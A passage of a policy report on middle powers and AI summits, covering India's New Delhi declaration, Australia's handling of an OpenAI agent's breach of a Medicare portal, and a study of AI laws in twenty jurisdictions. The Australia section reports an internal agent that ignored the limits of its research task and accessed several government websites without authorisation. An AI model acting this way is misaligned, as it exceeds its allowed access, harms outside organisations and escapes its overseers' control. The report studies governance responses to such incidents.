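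India also wanted investment. Singh and colleagues note that the country generates nearly a fifth of the world's data but has only about 3 percent of data centre capacity. Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment within two years, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The two largest pledges came from Indian conglomerates: $110 billion from Reliance over seven years and $100 billion from Adani by 2035. If both spend evenly over those periods, they will contribute roughly a quarter of Vaishnaw's figure in the first two years. Some of the foreign money was not new, such as Microsoft's $50 billion, which was an existing plan for the whole developing world.

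Computing power was the third aim. The government set a target of 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, by the end of 2026. It subsidises their use by Indian developers, partly to reduce dependence on foreign AI platforms, as techUK (2026), a British trade association, explains. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the American consultancy The Asia Group, lists the deals announced during the summit. Yotta, an Indian data centre company, would install about 21,000 of Nvidia's recent chips, and G42 would help build a supercomputer in India for universities, start-ups and the government.

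The day after Modi opened the summit, India joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative that the UAE had signed a month earlier. India and the United States also agreed on a US-India AI Opportunity Partnership, which covers data centres and access to processors. According to The Asia Group, the two governments promised in it to adopt regulation that puts growth ahead of restriction. The published terms of the Gulf chip deals had left out model safety, but India's agreement went further and favoured lighter rules.

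### What the declaration leaves out

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi text with its list of endorsers. The text differs most from the Bletchley declaration on the subjects of that first summit.

| Subject | Bletchley | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No mention of risk or harm; "potential security aspects" need more study |
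| Testing | Developers should test and evaluate their most powerful systems | No mention of testing; a voluntary collection of "tools, benchmarks and best practices" |
| Duties of developers | "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety | "industry-led voluntary measures" |

The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Six times, the countries merely "take note" of something, such as a charter on wider access to AI or a playbook on training workers. The declaration largely drops the pairing of opportunity and risk that Natorski found in other international texts, and the only drawback it describes is AI's growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources.

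Governments had settled this wording before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft it sent to member states on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text. Nolan reports that the declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than most people expected. Since the text had hardly changed, India may have used the extra day to collect signatures.

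### What ninety signatures measure

The United States, the UK, China, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Korea, Singapore and Australia all signed the New Delhi Declaration. Press reports give different totals because countries kept joining. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed. The ministry's list now has 92 entries. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus two organisations, but the 92 already include the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

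They take the long list of signatories as a sign that India had balanced competing approaches to AI, but the declaration may simply have demanded little. If each government will sign any text whose demands stay below some limit of its own, a host can get more signatures by demanding less, without changing any government's mind. The number of signatures would then reflect how easy the text was to sign and be weak evidence of how much the signatories agreed on. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did Iran and Israel.

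As with Paris, the totals alone cannot prove this, because the host also invited more countries. About 118 took part, according to Millennium Post, so roughly a quarter did not sign. At Bletchley, every country represented was listed in the declaration.

Five of the six countries that signed at Bletchley but not in Paris signed in New Delhi: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, the UK and the United States. Türkiye again did not sign. The United States signed although it was no keener on international rules than before. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, rejected global governance of AI and urged other countries to build on American technology, but he could support the declaration because it contained nothing he objected to.

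Britain's signature is harder to explain, because it had said it refused to sign in Paris over the text's weaknesses on global governance and national security. The New Delhi text mentions neither subject and covers the security of AI systems in a few vague phrases, so a government applying the same standard would have refused again. Britain may have lowered its standard or wanted to please India, but its signature makes it more likely that it refused in Paris partly to stay close to Washington.

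### Breadth and present harms as safety aims

India's supporters can answer that a safety regime covering 28 countries leaves out most of the world's people. Governments have little reason to accept rules they had no part in writing, and a broad, weak agreement may be a necessary first step towards a stronger one. The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a global AI commons* quotes one commentator's argument that safety norms "should not quietly become private infrastructure controlled by a few companies".

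They can also point to harms that people already face. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) argues that translating English tests is not enough to show whether a model works elsewhere. A health test written for Western users may contain few questions about tuberculosis, which is much more common in India. Safeguards can also fail in other languages, as many did against jailbreaks in Kiswahili in the joint test that Singapore led. A company that tests only in English would miss these failures, whatever it thinks about catastrophic risk.

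This is a good argument for a summit on present harms, but a weaker defence of the declaration India obtained, which doesn't mention discrimination, deepfakes, privacy or child abuse. Separate documents cover some of these harms, and IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list, includes one on child safety. Few governments would have found it hard to condemn them in the declaration as well. The case for breadth also depends on whether later hosts can keep the 90 countries while asking more of them. If the group holds together only when the text is this weak, its size will have become an obstacle.

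### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. Singh and colleagues count thirteen participating companies. The Asia Group names eleven of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI from abroad, and Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket from India. All seven foreign companies had already made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.

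The AI developers made two voluntary promises. The first is to study how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills. The second is to improve how they test their models in different languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests cover poorly. The Asia Group expects them to report progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

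Neither promise sets a danger threshold or a condition for withholding a model, so a company could keep both and still release a model that failed every test it ran. The multilingual promise could still change how companies deploy models more than many safety pledges do, because a developer that finds its safeguards failing in Telugu can retrain the model. Bhatia and colleagues worry that companies will treat the promise as a formality. They want independent evaluators, published results and regular reports on what the companies have fixed.

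The first promise is not due until June 2027, and the companies do not appear to have published a joint progress report by early December 2026. When reports arrive, it will be hard to credit the summit with them. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies of how people use their chatbots. Anthropic also announced evaluations with three Indian organisations during the summit, so it must have planned them beforehand. This looks like screening, in which companies sign promises they would have kept anyway. It would be clearer that the promise constrained a company if that company had never published such data and now began to.

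Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, told Nolan that having any commitments at all was "a good sign" and hoped for binding agreements later. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that risks people had discussed urgently in the corridors, from child safety to loss of control, "didn't make it to the official outcome".

Leading developers made new promises about frontier risk that year in Washington rather than New Delhi. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that at the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan with President Trump on independent audits and internal controls. Four of the six had also signed in New Delhi, but no middle power was a party to the Washington plan.

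### India's own institute and guidelines

India announced an AI safety institute on 30 January 2025, eleven days before the Paris summit. The institute distributes research among universities and other partners rather than relying on a large testing staff of its own. The government was already funding university projects on subjects such as bias and privacy. The institute cannot require a developer to hand over a model, and it does not appear to have published tests of a frontier model. It therefore belongs at level 3 only if its research partners' work on smaller systems counts.

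The IT ministry published India's AI governance guidelines in November 2025, three months before the summit. They rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, advise against a separate AI law for now, and propose a national database of AI incidents. They also give the safety institute a technical role in research, testing and standards. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The guidelines are level 2, and they resemble the New Delhi declaration closely enough to suggest that India took its domestic approach to the summit.

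Some Indians want the government to go beyond guidelines. *The door is open* (2026), an opinion article published in the Hindustan Times in September, urged it to use legislation to shape AI safety at home and set an example for other emerging economies. But analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said India is more immediately concerned with spreading AI and managing the consequences, because it is not building the most powerful models.

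### How far prestige explains it

Of the countries examined so far, India's conduct fits the prestige motive best. It volunteered to host, brought more than twenty heads of state or government to Delhi and chose a text that almost anyone could sign. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, celebrated the endorsements with the words "The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration". It also reported a Guinness record for the 250,946 people who took a Responsible AI Pledge within 24 hours. Both achievements were counts of signatures, and signing did not require developers to do anything.

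India changed the subject to suit a country with a huge market, few leading models and a shortage of computing power. It could have sought prestige with a summit like Bletchley, which had brought Britain plenty of attention by warning about catastrophe. Korea had similarly added innovation and energy-efficient chips to the agenda in 2024. Hosts seem to get their prestige from holding the summit and use the agenda to pursue their economic interests.

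There is also evidence for the access motive, since the investment pledges and the agreements with the United States came in the same week. But India probably did not need the declaration to get them. Washington wanted India in Pax Silica because of supply chains and China, and a declaration without safety demands merely avoided a quarrel. The motive with the least evidence is concern about severe risk. India signed warnings about it at Bletchley and in Seoul, then left the subject out when it controlled the agenda.

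### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Fabiola Gianotti, the former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the work, and the federal government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising it, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

So far the Swiss have announced themes close to India's. In a speech reported in La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Albert Rösti, the communications minister, said he wants developing countries to take part and AI governance to become "operational". He also named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats, on behalf of a coalition of about forty countries. In October 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, called India a key partner for Geneva and supported fair access to AI's benefits,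 according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

Singh and colleagues suggest that Switzerland could open talks on an international institution, modelled on CERN, to audit AI models independently. Countries that cannot afford their own tests would gain most from it. Gianotti would be an obvious person to propose it, but the Swiss government has not announced such a plan.

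## Australia: a breach that tested the commitments

Australia endorsed every summit text from Bletchley to New Delhi, but none of them required a company to tell a government when one of its models did something harmful in that government's country. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach in September, when OpenAI emailed an Australian government agency.

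Most of the commitments described so far concern what a developer does before releasing a model. The Medicare breach tested whether they were useful after something had gone wrong, in this case with a model OpenAI had not released.

### Ninety-two days

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model and was assigned to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which the agency Services Australia runs.

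OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach only in retrospect. In July it reported that one of its agents had compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and then searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for similar cases. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff found the email a day and a half later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

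| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The news travelled from the inbox to the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute |

A duty to notify would not have shortened the first period, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed; only better monitoring could have shortened it. A 24-hour deadline like the one in Korea's rules would have removed nearly all of the second period.

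Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he said the company had wanted "to understand more of the facts" first, and had since learned that it was better to give notice with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

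The government was slow too. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not ask for details until 22 September, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, according to the same reporting, but Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

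OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It apparently contacted them because the agents had affected them, regardless of what their governments had signed. We know about the Australian case because OpenAI investigated and reported what it found. If a developer did neither, there would be no case to study, so this one may make voluntary reporting look more reliable than it is.

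### What the agent reached

The direct harm seems to have been small. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and file names. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI also listed parts of internal program files and settings, and a small test file that the agent had created on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

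These descriptions come mostly from OpenAI, but Australian officials have not contradicted them. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there were no "broader compromises" to the country's network. The agents targeted more than the Medicare portal. OpenAI has confirmed that they accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites.

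### What Australia had in place

By June 2026, Australia had signed five summit texts, helped found the Network, started an AI safety institute and agreed on memoranda with two governments and two companies. OpenAI had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.

| Arrangement | Nearest provision | Duty to report an incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Summit texts, 2023 to 2026 | Seoul: joint steps "may include" monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents" | No |
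| OpenAI's Seoul pledge, 2024 | Testing, risk thresholds and public information about both | No |
| The Network, 2024 | Shared testing methods | No |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Monitoring, testing and sharing information | No |
| Memorandum with Canada, March 2026 | The institutes may exchange information on risks | No |
| Memorandum with Anthropic, April 2026 | Technical exchanges with the institute | No |
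| Memorandum with Microsoft, April 2026 | Technical exchanges and cybersecurity cooperation | No |
| Memorandum with the UK, May 2026 | The institutes aim to share information on emerging risks | No |

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces the Seoul wording, which comes from the Statement of Intent. The wording describes something governments might do together and contains no requests or requirements for developers.

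The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) gives the two countries' institutes 30 days to name responsible officials and 180 days to write a joint work plan. It sets no deadline for either institute to warn the other about anything.

The company agreements are even looser. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) and *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026) both end by disclaiming any legal effect. Anthropic (2026) described its memorandum in more generous terms than the signed text does, and promised to share its findings. Australia does not seem to have had a similar memorandum with OpenAI, but judging by these two, one would not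 have obliged OpenAI to report the breach.

The institute barely existed when the agent got into the Medicare portal. Less than four weeks earlier, on 25 May 2026, just over two years after Australia signed the Seoul Declaration, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described it as "currently being established". Australia did have some relevant expertise, because it had helped to run the Network's 2025 tests of how well agents can hack.

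Bello y Villarino and Fraser had already complained in March, in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (2026), that the plan amounted to little more than a single bullet point. The government had also dropped its own proposal for an advisory body of AI experts.

This agent got out during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, which shows another gap in OpenAI's pledge. A company could keep the pledge by testing a model thoroughly and deciding not to release it, yet still harm outsiders if the model had internet access during the test.

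### A breach that fitted no law well

Australian law generally puts the duty to report a breach on the organisation whose data or systems are affected. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must report a serious breach of personal information that it holds. Services Australia held the data in this case, and the agent apparently reached no personal information. The law on My Health Record, the national system of individual health records, did not cover a portal for aggregate statistics. Cybersecurity law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks on their own systems. None of these rules appears to have required OpenAI to report what its agent had done to another organisation's systems.

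Criminal law is harder to apply. The federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data covers a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. OpenAI says nobody intended the access, and an AI agent is not a legal person. Several Australian experts wanted a prosecution anyway. In November, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (McGuirk, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any law. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because of that uncertainty.

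After the Hugging Face incident but before the Medicare breach was public, *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, examined how criminal and privacy law might apply to such cases.

### Whether the institute helped afterwards

Services Australia's own security staff confirmed the flaw and worked on fixing it. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on 15 September, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The AI Safety Institute heard about four days later. It then took part in a rapid review of the government's response, under the PM&C's *Terms of Reference* of 24 September. (PM&C is the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.)

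There is no published record that the institute, its British and Canadian partners or the Network obtained information from OpenAI or helped contain the breach, though they may have done so privately. Repairing a vulnerable website is ordinary security work, and an AI institute has no special skill in it. The institute could have helped more by working out why the agent ignored the limits of its task and whether OpenAI's other models might do the same, but it would have needed access to the model or its records.

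PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate", though it found the company constructive afterwards. It also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but not for novel incidents of this kind. Officials were unsure how new the case was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

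In April, Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* had predicted part of this, warning that AI incidents did not fit any hazard in the national crisis framework and calling for a separate category. The government was already considering how such incidents might fit the framework. A standing instruction to tell the AI Safety Institute whenever a developer reported an incident would have taken almost no effort and might have saved several of the nine days.

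### From recommendations to a regulator

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator, which would enforce standards on any frontier AI company that wanted to operate in Australia. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that companies could face penalties for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents to the government quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, so its testing would have legal consequences, unlike testing by the institutes in Korea and Singapore.

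The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be room to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

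None of this is law yet. The review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, although Albanese's announcement went further. The recommendations created no reporting duty and gave no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans legislation in 2027 and has not said how large the penalties will be, so in early December 2026 Australia's response was still at level 2, a published document.

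OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, so a reporting requirement may be easy to pass. Deciding which incidents it should cover will be harder. If the law covers only incidents that cause serious harm, a developer might not have to report another breach like this one, whose direct effects Albanese called minor. The review's wording is broader and includes "misaligned behaviour", meaning actions that a model's developers did not intend. Taken literally, that could cover a huge number of trivial errors.

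The planned standards would also require security controls throughout a model's development. Unlike a reporting deadline, these controls could address the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. But the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to check the controls.

### Commitments or incident

Albanese had decided on national standards before he knew about the breach. FBC News' *'Just more bureaucracy'* (2026) reported on 15 July that he was setting up an AI office in his department and ending the government's case-by-case approach. The Nightly's *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies* quoted his argument that standards would "enhance our appeal to international investors". The April memoranda fit that aim, since both have more clauses on data centres, energy, skills and start-ups than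 on safety. Australia's conduct before September suggests an interest in access and investment more than an urgent fear of what frontier models might do.

The breach, however, is the obvious cause of both the regulator and the proposed offence of failure to prevent. In July a Greens senator, David Shoebridge, was calling for an independent regulator, which suggests that the government's plan did not include one. In November the government presented the regulator as a response to the breach. The proposed offence also came out of the review. A government that had never attended a summit might well have reacted in the same way.

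The summit commitments probably had some influence on the form of the response. The institute that will test models is the kind of body Australia supported in Seoul, and without it the government would have had to find or create another. The review's terms of reference also mention existing Australian work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting", which is close to the Seoul item on monitoring incidents. But that item had led to no reporting duty in Australia in two years, and within two months of learning about one breach the government was promising to legislate.

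## What twenty middle powers have put into law

No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach, and most other middle powers have no such law either. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidelines, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions for rules on general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks). Of the 382 provisions they found in place on 30 July 2026, only 85 (22 percent) were binding law.

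### How the researchers searched

The sample consists of the European Union, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, the UAE and the UK. It does not include Saudi Arabia. The researchers chose jurisdictions to cover a range of regions and levels of economic and diplomatic weight, and also considered which languages they could read. The selection was not random, so the 22 percent figure applies to these twenty jurisdictions and not to middle powers in general.

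The researchers looked for provisions in four areas:

- risk assessment, where someone must assess whether general-purpose AI could cause serious harm or disrupt a whole sector;
- evaluation, where someone must test a model or system, or check claims about it, and the text identifies what to test;
- prohibitions, where the text forbids a use, a capability or an outcome, or makes someone watch for serious incidents;
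- incident reporting, where someone must notify another body after a serious harm such as a death, major damage to infrastructure or a grave violation of rights.

The researchers recorded a "confirmed absence" in an area only after they had searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of the relevant ministries and regulators, found nothing, and had an outside expert check the results. If they could not finish the search, they marked the coverage as uncertain. This distinguishes a country without a rule from a country that nobody checked. A more thorough search could still find something they missed.

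### Many provisions, few duties

The study puts the number of jurisdictions that cover at least three of the four areas at sixteen in its abstract and fifteen in its conclusion. The difference may be Taiwan, which has an evaluation provision in the results table but none in the text. Both figures overstate what the group has put into law, because they include Chile on the basis of a bill that has not passed.

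The EU has 26 of the 85 binding provisions and Brazil has 18. The UK has 12, all in two statutes on online safety and crime, and none applies to developers of general-purpose models. Half the jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2025), a narrower count, similarly found comprehensive AI legislation in only three of 14 jurisdictions.

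Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. A regulator can test for a dangerous capability before a model is released, but it can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has misused the model. More than half of the prohibitions also don't specify how to detect a breach.

Few of the prohibitions address the severe risks that ministers named in Seoul. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. More address loss of control, but most of those are in Emirati documents. No prohibition takes effect at a capability threshold of the kind those ministers had planned.

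The study also lists 144 public bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI, 113 of which existed before they took on that role. This helps explain why the rules mostly cover how AI is used. A financial regulator can tell banks how to use a model, but it has no authority over the company that trained it. Schwab and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, since countries without frontier developers may sensibly regulate the companies they can reach. That is a good defence for rules on lending or recruitment, but a weaker one for rules on weapons, because someone who downloads an open model to help build a weapon is not a customer of any supervised company.

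Companies can face pressure to follow non-binding rules. An expert on Japan told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank that ignored the UAE central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence. Korea's Act is binding, but most investigations and fines are on hold during its grace period. The share of rules that are binding is therefore only a rough guide to what companies have to do.

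### Results for five countries

| Country | Provisions | Risk assessment | Evaluation | Prohibitions | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 16, of which 8 binding | Five binding provisions on AI businesses | An article on certification | Mostly restrictions, not outright bans | One voluntary provision, for financial companies |
| Singapore | 27, a few binding | One voluntary provision | Published tests and tools, none binding | A few outright bans | Recommended above a threshold not yet set |
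| UAE | 32, of which 2 binding | Two non-binding provisions | 15 provisions, from the central bank, a ministry and a Dubai free zone | Mostly advisory; ten target capabilities | None |
| India | 20, of which 1 binding | One non-binding provision, for a single sector | Guidelines and proposals | Mostly advisory; three target capabilities | Five provisions, one of them binding on online intermediaries |
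| Australia | 45, a few binding | One binding provision, on internet services | 25 provisions, 13 of them from New South Wales | Mostly advisory; six target capabilities | Two provisions, neither binding |

Korea has the fewest provisions of these five jurisdictions, but it is the only one with binding rules for AI developers across the whole economy. Australia has the most provisions of any jurisdiction outside the EU, so ranking the two by number of documents would wrongly put Australia ahead.

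The UAE is unusual in having two bodies created specifically for AI with enforcement powers, but only two binding provisions so far. Both provisions are data protection rules in the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own regulations. The sample has only two other such bodies, the EU's AI Office and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. One of the Emirati bodies dates from June 2026, so federal rules for it to enforce may follow.

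The Australian provisions closest to the Seoul ministers' concerns come from a state government, New South Wales. It requires its agencies to ask whether an AI system would resist being shut down and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. These provisions could stop an agency from using a model, but they don't require the developer to test it before release.

### Whether Korea requires developers to test

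The study contradicts itself about Korea. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but the chapter on evaluation lists two such provisions: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires adversarial testing of the most capable models, and Article 30 of Korea's AI Basic Act.

The abstract seems to be right. Article 30 is titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" in the Ministry of Science and ICT's official English list of articles, whereas Article 32 is titled "Obligation to ensure AI safety". The OECD describes the certification as voluntary, so a developer that never applied for a certificate would probably not be breaking the law.

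Article 32 requires developers above the compute threshold to assess risks. In practice, a developer could hardly assess a frontier model's risks without testing it. But the ministry would struggle to show that a developer had tested too little, because the duty doesn't specify which tests to run or what result would be unacceptable.

Article 35, a separate provision on high-impact AI, is even softer. A company "shall endeavor" to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, in the translation used in Sangchul Park's *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026).

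### Who must report an incident

Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty needs four things to be enforceable: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for missing it. Of the 27 provisions they found on reporting serious incidents, only three contain both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third requires Brazilian courts to report problems with their own use of generative AI within 72 hours. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and outside the EU no developer has a binding duty to report a serious incident.

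The study found no channel for reporting serious incidents in either Korea's Act or its decree, so the published deadlines Eichen described, which start with a report within 24 hours, probably rest on guidance that does not bind companies. A notice on how to carry out the Article 32 duties was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when BSA, a software industry association, asked the ministry to postpone it until work on revising the Act was finished.

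India has five reporting provisions, the most outside the EU. Two of them require notifying the national cybersecurity response team within six hours. India has also decided to attach no penalties to its planned database of AI incidents, so that companies are not afraid to report. This is reasonable, because a developer often knows about an incident before anyone else and can keep quiet. But OpenAI faced no Australian penalty for reporting and still waited weeks to disclose the Medicare breach. A reporting deadline without a fine might combine the advantages of both approaches.

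The study uses the OECD's definition of a serious incident, which requires serious harm to have occurred, so a duty based on it might not have covered the Medicare breach. Only two documents in the study, the EU's code for general-purpose models and Korea's guidance for financial companies, deal with incidents that have not yet caused harm, and neither is binding.

### What the study leaves out

Schwab and colleagues exclude voluntary industry commitments, so the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the safety frameworks of G42 and Naver do not appear in their figures. They also exclude defence and national security, where governments often keep the rules secret. A country could therefore have stricter controls on military AI than its results suggest.

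The researchers coded only what the texts require. They did not assess compliance or enforcement, or test whether the summits caused any of the laws. Their categories come partly from the EU's AI Act, so it is less surprising that the EU covers them most completely.

They used Anthropic's Claude models to help extract 471 of the 587 records. (The 587 include 205 confirmed absences.) A researcher then checked every field against the original text. No one on the team read Korean or Arabic well, so they relied on AI-assisted translation for documents in those languages and had experts resolve the doubtful passages. A misreading is therefore more likely for Korea and the UAE than for Australia. The confusion over Article 30 could equally come from a misreading or a drafting error.

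### Laws and signatures by date

The dates allow a rough comparison between rules and summits.

| Country | Rule or proposal | Date | Relation to the summits |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | AI ethics principles | December 2022 | 11 months before Bletchley |
| Korea | A parliamentary subcommittee approves an earlier AI bill | February 2023 | Nine months before Bletchley |
| Singapore | National strategy says the government will test frontier models | December 2023 | One month after Bletchley |
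| Singapore | Framework for generative AI | 30 May 2024 | Nine days after the Seoul Declaration |
| Australia | Proposal for mandatory guardrails | September 2024 | Four months after Seoul |
| Korea | AI Basic Act passes | December 2024 | Seven months after Seoul |
| India | AI governance guidelines | November 2025 | Three months before New Delhi |
| India | Binding rules for online intermediaries | 10 February 2026 | 11 days before the New Delhi declaration came out |

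Korea's earlier bill is another sign that the country was heading for a law anyway. It lapsed after civic groups and the national human rights commission objected. Park attributes the eventual law's resemblance to the EU's to domestic pressure from the science ministry, which wanted to extend its regulation to AI, and from activist groups, which wanted strong safeguards. The term "high-impact AI" came from a Canadian bill that expired in January 2025 rather than from the EU.

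Singapore's promise to test frontier models is more likely to have resulted from a summit, because testing was a main subject at Bletchley. But the national strategy containing the promise came out only a month later, so officials may have planned the promise beforehand. The framework of May 2024 must also have been nearly finished when Singapore endorsed the Seoul Declaration. Neither the strategy nor the framework is binding.

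The timing of Australia's proposal is consistent with the summit having prompted it. The proposal covered advanced general-purpose models as well as high-risk uses, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Australia*. But by July 2026, Australia still had no law requiring developers of such models to evaluate them.

Even where a law follows a signature, the explanation could be screening, meaning that the states that sign are those already inclined to legislate. Japan helped found the Network and has 25 provisions in the study, none of them binding. Taiwan, whose political status keeps it out of much international AI diplomacy, has two sectoral statutes in force. If taking part in this diplomacy reliably led to binding law, we would expect Japan to have more of it than Taiwan. But these are only two cases, and Japanese ministries may be obeyed without a statute.

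## Whether signing brings influence or access

A government that passes no AI law may still sign international texts in the hope of influencing how foreign developers build and release their models, or of securing access to those models for its own agencies and companies. Analysts disagree about how much influence middle powers can have. Some middle powers have gained access to chips and models, but the agreements linked to that access tend to call for looser regulation rather than safer models.

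### Leicht's case against global governance

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026), Leicht argued that people worried about AI risk should stop trying to control American and Chinese developers through other countries. He was addressing safety researchers, campaigners and their funders, but most of his reasons would apply to a government too.

He begins with the reasoning of safety advocates, which he rejects. They assume that the critical risks come from developing frontier models, which happens in the United States and China. They conclude that work in a middle power matters mainly if it changes what those two countries do, so they promote domestic laws, lobbying and treaties as ways to pressure both countries.

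His first premise is that domestic laws cannot do this for long. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which relies on the size of the European market. A developer that can't afford to build a separate product for Europe has to change how it builds the product for everyone. Leicht points out that the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement, and he expects developers to enlist the American government against any rule that becomes burdensome. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose models is an effective tool, but doubts that it achieves much more than California's transparency law.

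Leicht thinks international agreements are weaker still. Campaigners have asked the United Nations to set "red lines" for AI, and some say these would be useful once the public demands action. He replies that the UN has no real authority over an issue if a major power objects, and that no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy.

Leicht also argues that outside pressure works best when few people notice it. European officials were able to build up data protection rules gradually while technology regulation attracted little political attention. AI is now too prominent for that, and he doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European control over American AI companies.

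The attempt also has drawbacks. Opponents in the United States can dismiss safety rules as "European-style". In a middle power, advocates lose credibility when they ask the government to use scarce bargaining power on a global cause. Advocates also have limited staff and money, and Leicht would rather they used them on problems these governments can address.

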